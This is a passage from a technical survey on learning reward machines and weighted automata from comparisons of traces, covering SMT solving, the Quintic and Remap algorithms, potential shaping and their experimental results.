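The same proof works for comparisons, since the target machine reproduces every correct answer. But the guarantee covers only the order of the traces, not their totals. Suppose the only label is b, and the target gives rewards of 1 and 2 alternately. The right totals require two states, but a one-state machine that gives a reward of 1 for every b puts all the traces in the right order, so a teacher who checks only comparisons would accept it.

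Even without a teacher to confirm the result, the size of the smallest machine that fits a list of correct answers is a lower bound on the size of the target. More correct answers can raise this bound but never lower it.

### Whether the questions ever end

Ferreira and colleagues prove that their algorithm terminates if, for every n, every infinite sequence of growing observation sets contains a set that no n-state automaton fits. This condition always holds when the weights come from a finite set, because there are then only finitely many n-state automata and each counterexample eliminates at least one. For infinite sets of weights, they leave termination open in general.

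For a deterministic reward machine with exact undiscounted totals, we can prove that the loop eventually succeeds or moves on from each k. Once the transitions are fixed, each total gives a linear equation in the rewards. A counterexample adds an equation that the current rewards violate, which lowers the dimension of the solution set or leaves it empty. With four unknown rewards, the loop can therefore find at most five counterexamples to machines with the same transitions. Each k allows only finitely many sets of transitions, so the loop can find only finitely many counterexamples before it succeeds or moves on.

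Comparisons under the summed-return reading do not have this property. Suppose the target rewards only the first label in a trace, giving 2 for c and 1 for d, which requires two states. The comparisons so far are that d is better than the empty trace and c is better than d. A one-state machine that gives 2 for every c and 1 for every d fits them. The teacher replies that c is also better than dd, so the solver raises the reward for c to 3. The next counterexample is that c is better than ddd. If the teacher continues like this, the program never tries two states. The answer "dd is equal to d" would have ended the loop at once, because no one-state machine with a positive reward for d can give the two traces equal returns. Such a loop cannot occur under the ranked-outcome reading, because k states have only finitely many rankings.

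Ferreira and colleagues tested their SMT algorithm on more than 5,000 randomly generated problems. With two labels, it learned nondeterministic accept-or-reject automata of up to eight states. They compared it with WL*, an earlier algorithm that does not guarantee a minimal result, on the types of automata that both can handle. WL* consistently queried more values and produced automata up to ten times as large. The SMT algorithm was faster on 234 of the 397 problems that both completed.

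The teachers in these experiments could not check equivalence exactly, because no algorithm can decide it for weighted automata in general. Ferreira and colleagues instead tested each proposed automaton on a long list of sequences, 60,000 for a six-state target with two labels. Most counterexamples appeared early in the list, which suggests that it was long enough, but the tests showed only that the automata were correct on the listed sequences.

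When outcomes are ranked, a teacher can test a learned machine completely, but only if the teacher has the target as an explicit machine and not just an informal idea of the task. Bordais and Neider cite a well-known theorem that two deterministic automata with n and m states either accept the same sequences or disagree on some sequence of at most n + m − 2 labels. To check whether two machines rank traces the same way, the teacher can run them side by side and find one trace for each pair of states they can reach together. A three-state machine and a five-state machine have at most 15 such pairs. If both machines put these traces in the same order, they agree on all comparisons.

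A sufficiently informative list can replace the teacher. Rahmani and Fu define a characteristic sample for their preference automata and prove that their algorithm, which merges states instead of calling a solver, recovers the minimal automaton from it. But someone who does not know the target automaton cannot easily tell whether a list contains such a sample.

### When the smallest fit is wrong

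Under the ranked-outcome reading, the running example needs three states. Here is another of its three-state solutions:

| State | Next state on c | Next state on d | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (initial) | B | C | lowest |
| B | A | B | middle |
| C | A | C | highest |

The trace cd ends in B, dc ends in A, and cdcd passes through B, B and A before it ends in C. The machine therefore reproduces both answers, but d alone also ends in C. An agent maximizing rank would go straight to the desk without coffee and stop there.

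The person can rule out this machine and every other three-state solution by answering that cdcd is better than the empty trace, c and d, because each of those solutions gives its highest rank to at least one of these three traces. The minimum then rises to four states. One four-state solution stays in the initial state on c and moves to a second state on d, to a third on the next c and to a fourth on the next d. The fourth state has the highest rank, the second has the next highest, and the other two rank lowest. This machine is still wrong, because it gives dcd, which has one delivery, the same rank as cdcd. The machine that counts deliveries up to two has five states, and the loop will not return it until the answers rule out every smaller machine.

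The smallest machine is more likely to be unique when there is more data. Ulyantsev and colleagues counted the smallest automata that fitted random lists of accepted and rejected sequences. When the sequences came from 12-state automata, all 100 lists of 60 sequences had more than one smallest automaton. With 300 sequences per list, 8 of the 100 did. Comparisons would probably need longer lists to single out one machine, because under the summed-return reading they leave the rewards undetermined as well as the transitions.

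The same paper shows how to list all the smallest automata. After each solution, the program adds a clause that excludes that solution's transitions and runs the solver again, until no solutions remain. Without the numbering rule, the list would also include many renamed copies of the same automata. Listing the automata took 63 seconds on average for 12 states and 60 sequences when the solver reused work from earlier runs. With comparisons, such a list could help in choosing the next question, ideally a pair of sequences that the listed automata rank differently.

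Coarse information about every trace may not determine a unique smallest machine. Michaliszyn and Otop give an example in which the teacher reveals only whether each total is positive, and it is positive for every non-empty trace except a. Two different two-state machines fit. Both give a reward of −1 for a and 2 for b in the initial state, and 2 for either label in the other state. In the first machine, both labels lead from the initial state to the other state. In the second, a does, but b leads back to the initial state. Comparing ba with b would distinguish the machines, since both give b a total of 2, but the first gives ba a total of 4 and the second gives it 1.

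### What remains open at the right size

Even if the program has found the right number of states and the right transitions, the list may not exercise every transition, as with the delivery machine's reward for picking up a second coffee. An unused transition's destination is as arbitrary as its reward. Ulyantsev and colleagues make every unused transition a loop, which at least prevents the same automaton from appearing several times in their list of automata. The loop happens to be right for the delivery machine, because an agent that already has coffee still has it after another c.

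Further answers can settle an unused transition only if the transition is possible. If the robot can hold only one cup at a time, no trace will contain a second c before a d. The reward for that second c has no effect in that environment, but it could matter a great deal if someone fits a larger tray. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that there are no guarantees when the new environment allows very different situations from the old one. The learned reward then depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in biases.

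Rewards can also be wrong in ways that cancel out. Suppose we change the delivery machine by adding t to the reward for every visit to the desk, with or without coffee, and subtracting t from the reward for picking up a coffee when empty-handed. Each of the three traces in the running example has as many of these pickups as visits to the desk, so their returns stay the same for any t. Setting t = −1 gives the earlier machine that gives no reward for deliveries. If the person also says that d is equal to the empty trace, t must be 0.

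Some cancelling changes survive many more comparisons. Give each state q a number Φ(q), its potential, and change every reward to

ρ′(q, a) = ρ(q, a) + Φ(δ(q, a)) − Φ(q).

The potentials telescope, as in the construction for ranks, so the return of a trace from u₀ to uₙ changes only by Φ(uₙ) − Φ(u₀). If "carrying" has a potential of ½ and "empty-handed" has 0, the new delivery machine gives a reward of ½ for picking up a coffee when empty-handed and ½ for delivering it. The returns of cdcd, cd and dc become 2, 1 and ½, so both answers still hold.

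Whether a change of this kind preserves every comparison depends on where the traces end:

- If all compared traces end in states with the same potential, every return changes by the same amount and every answer survives. This would be the case if each recording continued until the agent had delivered its last coffee.
- If traces can end anywhere, every "better" answer survives as long as the potentials differ by less than the smallest gap between unequal returns, which is 1 for the delivery machine. "Equal" answers can fail. The delivery machine gives cd and cdc the same return, but the new machine gives cdc ½ more.
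- With discounting, the new state's potential gets a factor of γ, as ranks did, and the return changes by γⁿΦ(uₙ) − Φ(u₀). For traces of different lengths, the final potential then has to be 0 to guarantee that every answer survives.

Skalse and colleagues study the same changes, called potential shaping, for infinite discounted trajectories. They prove that potential shaping preserves the order of the returns if all initial states have the same potential. Multiplying all rewards by a positive factor also preserves the order, as does changing rewards on transitions that can never occur. They do not claim that this list is complete. Even the exact returns of all these trajectories would not be enough to distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping with a potential of 0 in the initial states. If people can also compare fragments that start and stop anywhere, potential shaping generally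 no longer preserves the order.

Including some unfinished behaviours among the comparisons, such as cd against cdc, therefore helps. Potential shaping does not change which behaviour is best for an agent with an unlimited future. But if the working day can end at any moment, an agent that earns ½ for a pickup has a reason to end the day holding an undelivered coffee.

Ranking traces correctly may also not be enough to determine the best behaviour when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent can make one delivery for certain, or take a 40% chance of two deliveries and a 60% chance of none. One delivery is worth 1 and none is worth 0. If two are worth 2, the gamble is worth 0.8 on average, so the agent should make the single delivery. If two are worth 3, the gamble is worth 1.2, so the agent should take it. The order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases. Skalse and colleagues therefore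 conclude that error-free comparisons do not generally determine the best behaviour in random environments.

Errors in the comparisons can be informative because, in a common model of human choice, people make more mistakes when two returns are close. With a typical setting, they choose the better trace 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 88% if it is 2. Enough repeated answers would reveal the size of each gap, although Skalse and colleagues stress that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. A solver that treats each answer as a fixed constraint cannot use this information.

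### Fewer states can mean larger rewards

Minimising the number of states can also make some rewards very large in magnitude. Michaliszyn and Otop prove this for a teacher who reveals only whether a total is negative, zero or positive. They construct a family of machines, one for each n, with three labels and rewards of −1, 0 and 1. For n = 10, the machine has 32 states. The smallest machine that gives the same signs has only 12, but if all its rewards are whole numbers, some must have a magnitude of at least 512. The largest magnitude grows exponentially with n.

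The original machine's extra states record whether the first important label was a or b. If it was a, the total stays at 1 unless b follows at every remaining step, in which case the last b brings it down to 0. The smaller machine tracks only the position in the trace. For its total to end at exactly 0 on such a trace, the reward for a must equal the sum of the penalties for b at all later positions. From the last position back to the first, the rewards must therefore be 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, or a multiple of these.

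Comparing a trace with the empty trace reveals the sign of its total, so the result applies directly to a person who makes only such comparisons. Comparing two nonempty traces is more informative. The original machine gives a total of 1 whether *a* comes at the first position or the second, so a person with that machine in mind would call the two traces equal. The smaller machine gives them totals of 512 and 256, so this one answer rules it out.

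But ordinary comparisons can also lead to exponentially large rewards. Suppose the labels are a₁ to a₁₀, and the person says that a₁ is better than the empty trace, a₂ is better than a₁a₁, a₃ is better than a₂a₂, and so on up to a₁₀. A one-state machine fits, but each reward must be more than twice the one before. With whole numbers, the smallest possible rewards are 1, 3, 7, 15, …, 1,023. A two-state machine can fit the same ten comparisons with no reward above 10. It gives a reward of i for aᵢ if that is the first label in the trace, and 0 for any later label.

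Numbers of this size are harmless in exact arithmetic, but they affect how the machine ranks new traces. The one-state machine ranks a₉a₉a₉ above a₁₀, while the two-state machine ranks it below, and the ten answers don't determine which is right. One precaution is to run the loop with several limits on the rewards and show the person the smallest machine for each limit. In this example, a limit of 10 gives the two-state machine, and a limit of 1,023 or more gives the one-state machine.

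## Learning from comparisons of totals: the Quintic algorithm

Unlike a solver that works from a fixed list of answers, Quintic chooses its own comparisons, and it builds a machine from the traces it has compared. It must work out which traces lead to the same state, and their returns alone do not show this. In the delivery machine, the empty trace ε, cd and cdcd have returns of 0, 1 and 2, but all three leave the agent empty-handed and therefore in the same state. The traces ε and c both have a return of 0 but lead to different states. If two traces lead to the same state, any ending adds the same amount to both returns.

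### A test for separate states

Suppose traces u and v lead to the same state, and let g be the sum of the rewards the machine gives for an ending e read from there. Then

G(ue) = G(u) + g and G(ve) = G(v) + g.

Two things follow:

- G(ue) − G(ve) = G(u) − G(v), so adding e to both traces cannot change their order;
- both returns change by g, so e cannot help one trace and hurt the other, or help one and leave the other unchanged.

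If a person's answers break either condition, u and v must lead to different states. In the delivery example, suppose the person says d is as good as the empty trace ε, but cd is better than c. Then d adds no reward after ε but adds some after c, so these two prefixes need separate states and no one-state machine fits. If a set of traces all need separate states, the search over sizes can start at the number of traces in the set, as in the shortcut by Ulyantsev and colleagues.

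A similar check uses two endings, e and f. If the prefixes u and v lead to the same state and ue is better than uf, then ve must be better than vf. The earlier answers "cc is better than cd" and "dd is better than dc" break this condition for the prefixes c and d, so the solver had to send them to different states.

The test works in only one direction. No comparison can separate the two states of the earlier machine that alternates between rewards of 1 and 2 for b.

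With a discount factor γ, an ending adds γ^|u|·g to the return of u and γ^|v|·g to the return of v. These amounts have the same sign, so the second condition still holds, but the first holds only for traces of equal length. For example, take a one-state machine with γ = 0.9 and rewards of 1 for c and 0 for d. The traces ε and dd tie at 0, but appending c to each gives returns of 1 and 0.81. If values are instead products of positive factors, an ending multiplies both values by the same amount, so both conditions hold.

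### A table of unknown rewards

Quintic keeps its comparisons in a table adapted from L*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning automata that accept or reject sequences. The table has a row for each trace in a set S, which at first contains only the empty trace, and for each trace that extends a member of S by one label. The columns stand for endings, starting with the empty one. The cell for trace s and ending e contains an unknown, T(se), for the reward of the state reached after se. If two cells have the same combined trace se, they contain the same unknown.

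Because Quintic attaches rewards to states, the total for a trace grows by

Val(sσ) = Val(s) + T(sσ), with Val(ε) = T(ε) = 0,

where σ is a single label. A comparison between two traces therefore becomes an inequality or equation between sums of unknowns.

To turn the table into a machine, Quintic needs to know which unknowns are equal. It treats two traces as leading to the same state if their rows match in every column. The table must also meet two conditions:

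- Closed: the row for every one-label extension matches the row for some trace in S. This gives every transition a destination.
- Consistent: if two traces in S have matching rows, their extensions by the same label also have matching rows. This makes each destination unique.

If the table is not closed, Quintic adds the unmatched extension to S. If it is not consistent, some label σ and ending e distinguish two rows that looked alike, and Quintic adds σe as a column. It must also add every prefix of σe, because the total for a trace depends on the totals for its prefixes. Each new row or column adds unknowns and comparisons.

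### What comparisons reveal about single rewards

The reward for a step is the difference between two totals. For a step from s to sσ and another from s′ to s′σ′, we can write the difference between the two rewards in two ways:

1. T(sσ) − T(s′σ′) = [Val(sσ) − Val(s′σ′)] − [Val(s) − Val(s′)]
2. T(sσ) − T(s′σ′) = [Val(sσ) − Val(s)] − [Val(s′σ′) − Val(s′)]

A comparison gives only the sign of a bracket. The signs of the two brackets in a formula determine the relation between T(sσ) and T(s′σ′) as follows:

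| | Second bracket positive | Second bracket zero | Second bracket negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bracket positive | unknown | > | > |
| First bracket zero | < | = | > |
| First bracket negative | < | < | unknown |

Hsiung and colleagues turn this into a rule for each valuation:

| Valuation | Rule | Undecided cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Try formula 1, then formula 2 | Both formulas give "unknown" |
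| Discounted sum, s and s′ equally long | Same as for the sum | Same as for the sum |
| Discounted sum, s and s′ of different lengths | Use formula 2 only | Both rewards positive or both negative |
| Product of positive factors | Same as for the sum | Same as for the sum |
| Final class | Compare sσ with s′σ′ directly | None |

The rule for products works because a factor is the ratio of two values, and logarithms turn ratios into differences. Formula 2 then shows whether each factor is greater than, less than or equal to 1. For a discounted sum, formula 1 works only if both steps have the same discount.

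For sums, formula 2 always gives an answer if either reward is 0 or if the rewards have opposite signs. Quintic can therefore fail to get an answer only when both rewards are positive or both are negative. In those cases, the rules can prove that the rewards are equal only if the traces tie both before and after the step. With discounting and traces of different lengths, the rules can never prove that two such rewards are equal.

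Quintic cannot settle the earlier example of the two deliveries in cdcd, however many comparisons it makes, because returns rise with the number of deliveries whatever positive reward each one gives.

### Guessing the remaining equalities

Quintic uses MaxSMT to guess which unknowns are equal. The comparisons are hard constraints, and each undecided pair of unknowns adds a soft constraint that the two are equal. The solver looks for values that satisfy every comparison and as many of these equalities as possible. Quintic then groups unknowns that have the same value and treats them as equal when it checks whether rows match.

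A guess with more equalities tends to have more matching rows and so fewer states. But different states can have the same reward, so the guess with the most equalities does not always give the smallest machine. Hsiung and colleagues use the objective only to choose which guesses to try first.

They also tested an additional objective that scores the table a guess would produce. The table gets one point for every pair of matching rows, plus a bonus if it is closed, or twice that bonus if it is both closed and consistent. The bonus is one more than the number of pairs of rows, so points for matching rows can never outweigh it. With three rows in S and six extensions, for example, there are 36 pairs, so the bonus is 37 for a closed table and 74 for a closed and consistent one. The solver maximises this score first and then the number of equalities.

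### The four-state example

Hsiung and colleagues illustrate Quintic with a target that has two labels, a and b, and four states with rewards of 0, 1, 3 and 5. The initial state has reward 0.

| State (by reward) | Next state on a | Next state on b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |

The transitions from state 5 play no part in what follows. With ε, a and b in S, the table contains seven unknowns:

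| Trace | ε | a | b | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ | v₇ |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| True total | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

The learner sees neither of the last two rows. It asks for comparisons and translates the answers:

- "a is better than ε" becomes v₁ + v₂ > v₁, so v₂ is positive;
- "b is better than aa" becomes v₁ + v₃ > v₁ + v₂ + v₄, so v₃ > v₂ + v₄;
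- "ba is equal to bb" becomes v₁ + v₃ + v₆ = v₁ + v₃ + v₇, so v₆ = v₇.

Since v₁ = 0, the complete order of the seven traces gives

0 < v₂ < v₂ + v₄ < v₃ < v₂ + v₅ < v₃ + v₆ = v₃ + v₇.

Applying the rules to each of the 21 pairs of unknowns settles ten: v₁ is smaller than the other six, v₂ < v₃, v₄ < v₃, v₄ < v₅, and v₆ = v₇. The 11 undecided pairs include v₂ and v₄, which are equal in the target, and v₃ and v₆, which differ.

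The order allows at most six of the 11 equalities to hold together, and six hold only if v₂ = v₄ and v₃ = v₅ = v₆ = v₇. The smallest whole numbers that work are 1 for the first group and 3 for the second. With these values, the table is closed and consistent. It gives a machine with only three states, in which the agent stays in the state with reward 3 after the first b.

This is the same wrong machine that Hsiung and colleagues use to illustrate feedback. It gives ba a total of 6, when the correct total is 8. A teacher who rejects it returns ba as a counterexample, together with one of two kinds of feedback:

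- strong feedback gives the correct total, Val(ba) = 8;
- weak feedback only excludes the machine's total, Val(ba) ≠ 6.

Quintic stores the feedback as a statement about Val(ba), because the corresponding equation in the state rewards depends on the transitions. In the three-state machine, ba visits the state with reward v₃ twice, so strong feedback means 2v₃ = 8. In a machine where ba ended in the state with reward v₂, the same feedback would mean v₃ + v₂ = 8.

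With strong feedback, Quintic can keep the three states and change v₃ to 4, leaving v₂ at 1. If the teacher then replies that b has a total of 3, no value of v₃ satisfies both answers, so the guess fails.

Learning can take much longer with weak feedback. The comparisons allow any positive v₂ and any v₃ larger than 2v₂, and each answer rules out only one value for one total. If rewards can be any fraction, the learner could try v₃ = 3, 4, 5 and so on forever. But if it knows that every reward is 0, 1, 3 or 5, the only possibilities are v₂ = 1 with v₃ = 3 or 5, so two equivalence queries are enough to reject the guess.

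Two more comparisons could have ruled out the guess without any numerical feedback. In the target, b ties with aaa, and ba ties with aaaaab. In the three-state machine, the first tie requires v₃ = 3v₂, and the second requires 2v₃ = 5v₂ + v₃, which simplifies to v₃ = 5v₂. These cannot both hold when v₂ is positive. Quintic did not make these comparisons because aaa and aaaaab were not in its table.

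### Searching through chains of guesses

A guess often leads to a table that is not closed or not consistent. Quintic then expands the table, compares the new traces and makes another guess that must be compatible with the first. If an early guess is wrong, this alternation of guesses and expansions might continue forever without producing the right machine.

Hsiung and colleagues prevent this with iterative deepening, which limits the length of the chains and gradually raises the limit. Quintic starts with a budget of M guesses. Each guess uses one unit, and backtracking (removing the latest guess) returns it. If no chain within the budget leads to a correct machine, Quintic discards the chains, increases M by 1 and starts again. The budget limits guesses, so the number of states rises only indirectly, as the table grows.

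A failed grouping of the unknowns may still be right. Suppose the states after b and ba have the same reward but different futures. In a table with only the empty ending as a column, their rows match, so the machine merges them and the teacher rejects it. The mistake was to merge the states, since their rewards really are equal. Quintic therefore excludes a failed grouping only for tables with at most the current number of unknowns, m:

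if the table has at most m unknowns, then not this grouping.

In a larger table, another column may separate the two states, and the same equality can be part of a correct solution. If Quintic has excluded every grouping for m unknowns, it must expand the table. It also adds each counterexample and all its prefixes to S, which directs the expansion towards traces where the machine was wrong.

### The proofs and their assumptions

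Hsiung and colleagues use iterative deepening to prove that the search is complete. Quintic tries all chains within a budget of one guess, then two, and so on, so it eventually reaches any finite chain that leads to the target. This argument works only if each stage ends. A table with m unknowns has only finitely many groupings, but Quintic also tries every set of numbers that fits a grouping, and there may be infinitely many such sets. The formal definition requires a finite set of rewards, which avoids the problem. But the same paper lists the rational numbers as the possible rewards for sums, and then weak feedback can keep Quintic on one grouping forever, as in the four-state example.

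Strong feedback closes this gap for sums, with or without a known discount. Quintic can then receive only finitely many counterexamples before it succeeds or abandons the grouping, by the earlier argument for exact totals.

The proof of minimality relies on the claims that every table matching the target gives the same machine once duplicate rows are merged, and that Quintic reaches such a table by the shortest chain. A more direct argument does not depend on the chain's length. An accepted machine gives every trace its correct total, so it also gives the correct reward at every step. If two of its states have different rows, some ending produces different rewards from those two states, so any machine with the correct totals and state rewards must keep them separate. This argument assumes that Quintic gives different numbers to unknowns in different groups, since otherwise it could keep two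 identical states apart.

Quintic returns the smallest machine for the exact totals, which can be larger than the smallest machine for the comparisons. In the four-state example, states 0 and 1 have the same successors. Merging them into one initial state with reward 1 raises every total by 1, so three states are enough to order all traces correctly. Quintic keeps the fourth state because it requires the empty trace to have a total of 0.

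The guarantees also depend heavily on the teacher. In an equivalence query, Quintic's teacher checks exact totals, so it must reject a machine that doubles every reward, even though that machine orders all traces correctly. Even weak feedback requires the teacher to know that a particular total is wrong. In the Remap paper, Hsiung and colleagues define a looser equivalence that requires only the same order, but their analysis uses the exact kind. If a teacher checked only the order of totals, Quintic would lose the numerical feedback its search relies on. A learner could then respond to each counterexample by raising a reward, as in the earlier example where c was better than d, dd, ddd and so on.

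A teacher that has the target as an explicit machine can check totals with the side-by-side method used for ranked outcomes. It compares the rewards of each pair of states that the two machines reach together.

The teacher must also report ties correctly. In the delivery machine, ε and c tie. If the teacher has to pick a winner and chooses c, Quintic infers that T(c) is positive. No later guess can correct this, because Quintic guesses only about relations that the comparisons leave undecided. A teacher who overlooks small differences can also give contradictory answers. Suppose each b is worth 0.4 and the teacher notices only differences of at least 0.5. The teacher would call ε and b equal, and b and bb equal, but would say that bb is better than ε. No machine fits all three answers.

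Finally, the learner must know how the teacher calculates totals. Suppose the teacher uses a discount factor of 0.8 and the learner assumes 0.9. To reproduce the teacher's totals, the learner would have to multiply the reward at step n by (8/9)ⁿ. If the target keeps giving 1 for each delivery, the learner's machine would need a different reward for each one, so no finite machine would fit and the search would never end.

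### Results on 25 targets

Hsiung and colleagues tested Quintic on 25 target automata, including simplified office and crafting tasks. They do not list how many states or labels each target has. For each valuation, they tried strong and weak feedback, with and without the additional objective, and ran each variant 100 times per target. The Z3 solver used exact fractions, and a simulated teacher answered every query correctly. The baseline was Remap, which received strong feedback and never needs to backtrack.

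Quintic learned all 25 targets. The paper shows the detailed results as bar charts. The next table gives the highest labelled mark on each chart's axis, which is a rough guide to the largest averages across all valuations and variants.

| Target | Comparisons | Inequalities | Undecided pairs | MaxSMT calls | Total MaxSMT time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| testB | 40 | 40 | 300 | 30 | 40 s |
| simple_rm_A | 100 | 300 | 10 | 8 | 0.2 s |
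| simple_rm_B1 | 400 | 6,000 | 150 | 20 | 40 s |
| simple_rm_B4 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 400 | 20 | 5 min |
| simple_rm_B7 | 1,500 | 60,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 25 min |
| simple_office_t4_C | 600 | 4,000 | 40 | 20 | 2 s |
| simple_craft_t105_A | 400 | 6,000 | 300 | 20 | 2 s |

The number of equivalence queries was small, with no axis marked above 6. It stayed small even with weak feedback, which suggests that the learner had a finite list of possible rewards in these tests.

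From simple_rm_B1 to simple_rm_B7, the number of MaxSMT calls stayed at about 20, but the total time rose from roughly 40 seconds to 25 minutes. The average call went from about 2 seconds to more than a minute because the problems were larger. The number of comparisons does not predict solving time well, since testB needed far fewer comparisons than the office task but took much longer. The number of undecided pairs does not fully explain the difference either. Both testB and the crafting task had more undecided pairs than the office task, but the crafting task took only about 2 seconds.

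The inference rules settled most pairs in the largest problems. The table for simple_rm_B7 had about 1,000 unknowns, which makes nearly 500,000 pairs, but the rules left only about 1,500 undecided. This is probably because most steps in such tasks have a reward of 0, and formula 2 settles every pair that includes a zero.

Discounted sums and products were harder than plain sums and generally left the most pairs undecided. For some targets with discounting, the MaxSMT objective had more than 1,000 terms, although Quintic typically made at most 50 guesses. The final class left no pairs undecided and needed the fewest MaxSMT calls. Even so, Quintic took more solver time than Remap under all four valuations, except on trivial targets.

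Quintic also made at least as many comparisons as Remap on average. Its tables are larger because they must include every prefix of an ending, and wrong guesses add rows and columns that a correct guess would not. It also collected many more inequalities because of these expansions.

Strong feedback tended to reduce solver time but did not consistently reduce the number of guesses. The additional objective slightly reduced the numbers of guesses, unknowns, undecided pairs and inequalities, but it increased the total time because solving for two objectives took longer than solving for one.

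In two further experiments, Hsiung and colleagues removed parts of the algorithm. Without iterative deepening, Quintic still learned all 25 targets for sums, discounted sums and final classes. For products, even with the additional objective, it failed to terminate on some targets because it followed an endless chain of table expansions. Iterative deepening is therefore needed in practice for products, while for the other valuations it mainly supports the proof.

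The other experiment kept iterative deepening but stopped adding counterexamples to the table. Runs on some targets, including simple_craft_t105_A, then ran out of memory. Quintic still expanded the table when it had excluded every grouping, but it tended to add the shortest missing trace, whether or not that trace was relevant to the error. On simple_office_t4_C with plain sums, the number of MaxSMT calls rose to a maximum of about 150.

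No person answered these comparisons. People typically took three to five seconds per answer in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, and at that rate 1,500 comparisons would take between 75 minutes and just over two hours. That is feasible, but Quintic would need every answer to be correct, including the ties.

No revised version of Quintic or direct successor appears to have come out by December 2026. The closest later work is by Ferreira and colleagues, who describe themselves as the first to use SMT for active learning of weighted automata. They do not cite Quintic, which had used an SMT solver for a closely related class of automata 18 months earlier. The Remap paper, which Hsiung and colleagues presented at the verification conference CAV in 2025, leaves inconsistent answers and more realistic models of preference to future work.

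## Learning from comparisons of ranked outcomes

Quintic has to guess which rewards are equal because comparisons of totals often don't determine this. Comparisons of ranked outcomes show it directly, because "equal" means that two outcomes have the same rank, and "better" means that they have different ranks and therefore different states.

Before it calls a solver, a program can therefore sort the compared traces into blocks of equals and use the "better" answers to order the blocks, as in the construction of the tree-shaped machine. If the answers put all the blocks in a single order, the program can number them, which fixes the rank of every compared trace and leaves only the transitions unknown. If the answers leave some blocks unordered, the solver must also decide how to rank them and whether any of them share a rank.

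### A lower bound from strict answers

Strict answers also show that certain prefixes need separate states. Suppose a person says that ue is better than ve, where e is a common ending. If the prefixes u and v led to the same state, ue and ve would also end in the same state and have the same rank. Therefore u and v conflict. As before, the number of states is at least the size of any set of prefixes that all conflict with one another.

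Common endings can raise this bound above the number of ranks. In the garden, the empty trace ε, d (only daisies) and o (only orchids) all have the lowest rank, but three answers separate them:

- "od is better than d" separates o from ε;
- "od is better than dd" separates o from d;
- "do is better than o" separates d from ε.

Adding one trace for each of the other three ranks, such as t, dt and td, gives a set of six traces once the answers show that their ranks differ. The garden automaton also has six states.

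For automata that accept or reject traces, Heule and Verwer, in *Using a satisfiability solver to identify deterministic finite state automata*, find a set of prefixes that all conflict with one another and use its size as the first number of states, k, to try. Finding the largest such set can take too long, so they build one greedily, starting with the prefix that has the most conflicts and adding prefixes that conflict with all those already chosen. They then give each prefix in the set its own state number, which also removes many renamed copies of the same automaton. On benchmark automata with 16 to 21 states, this lower bound on k was at most about five states below the true minimum.

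Even on small examples, the bound can be lower than the number of states needed. If we add to the running example the earlier answers that cdcd is better than ε, c and d, the smallest machine has four states, but at most three prefixes all conflict with one another. If the person also says that ε, c, d and dc are equal, the bound rises to four. The trace cd is then better than d, so c and ε conflict, and both conflict with cd and cdcd.

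### Solving only for the ranks

Remap, by Hsiung and colleagues, keeps its answers in the same kind of table as Quintic. It makes enough comparison queries to sort all the traces in the table. When two traces tie, it replaces their unknowns with a single one throughout the table. The table then has no more distinct unknowns than ranks, so Remap can identify matching rows without guessing.

The Remap paper illustrates this with two labels, a and b. The target gives rank 1 to any number of a's followed by a single b, and rank 0 to everything else. The learner proceeds as follows:

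1. It compares ε, a and b. The first two tie, so they share the unknown x, and b is better, so it gets the unknown y.
2. No existing state matches the row for b, so the learner adds b as a second state and asks about ba and bb. Both tie with ε.
3. The table now gives a two-state machine. In the initial state, a loops and b leads to the second state, from which either label leads back.
4. The learner tells Z3 that y > x and that both must be 0 or 1. Z3 returns x = 0 and y = 1.
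5. The teacher rejects the machine because it gives bab rank 1 instead of 0. The learner adds bab and its prefixes to the table.
6. The rows for ε and ba match, but adding a b to each gives b and bab, which have different ranks. The learner therefore adds a column for the ending b.

The table now has three different rows, and the teacher accepts the resulting three-state machine:

| Trace | No ending | Ending b |
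|---|---|---|
| ε | x | y |
| b | y | x |
| ba | x | x |

The transitions came entirely from matching rows. Z3 had only to find numbers for x and y.

Hsiung and colleagues prove that this method gives the smallest machine. If the table is closed and consistent after equal unknowns are merged, every machine it can produce fits all the answers, and any other machine that fits them has more states. Two rows that differ in some column belong to conflicting traces, so each distinct row needs its own state, and the machine has exactly one state per distinct row. The transitions are also forced, because each one-label extension matches only one of these rows.

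Remap avoids a difficult search because it can query any comparison missing from the table. With a fixed list of comparisons, some cells may be missing, and Rahmani and Fu prove that deciding whether k states are enough is then NP-complete.

After each rejection, Remap either learns the true value of another rank or needs another state. It therefore makes at most n + r − 1 equivalence queries, where n is the number of states in the target and r is the number of permitted ranks. In the example, the limit is four and Remap used two.

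These proofs assume that the teacher reveals the true rank of each counterexample, but it follows from the definitions that the order alone would be enough. The table already orders all its ranks, so any numbers that respect this order give the traces the same order. A teacher who checked only the order would never reject the numbers, and each counterexample would be a pair of traces in the wrong order. Adding both traces to the table would force at least one new state. Remap is therefore better suited than Quintic to a person who can compare traces but not score them.

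A teacher who cannot check a machine exactly can test it on random traces. Hsiung and colleagues calculate how many tests are enough for the final machine to misrank at most a fraction ε of traces, with probability at least 1 − d. The k-th proposed machine needs

(ln(1/d) + k ln 2) / ε

tests, rounded up. With an error of 1% and a probability of 95%, the first machine needs 369 tests and the tenth needs 993. The guarantee applies only to traces from the distribution that the tests used.

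Hsiung and colleagues tested Remap on 14 tasks with a simulated teacher. Four were office errands, such as delivering coffee and mail. The other ten came from CraftWorld, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and builds objects in a set order. With exact checking, Remap always learned the right machine. As the number of random tests grew, Remap learned the right machine more often, and agents trained on the learned machines came closer to the best possible performance.

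In the runs with exact checking, the number of comparisons closely followed 0.21 × N ln N, where N is the number of traces in the table, or about 1,460 comparisons for 1,000 traces. Sorting 1,000 traces with no ties would take more than 8,500 on average, so having few ranks greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed.

*PALS*, a newer paper by Fishell, Kouteili and colleagues, also extends L* with a source of preferences. It learns policies for games instead of reward machines, and the source's preferences can change as the learner asks more questions.

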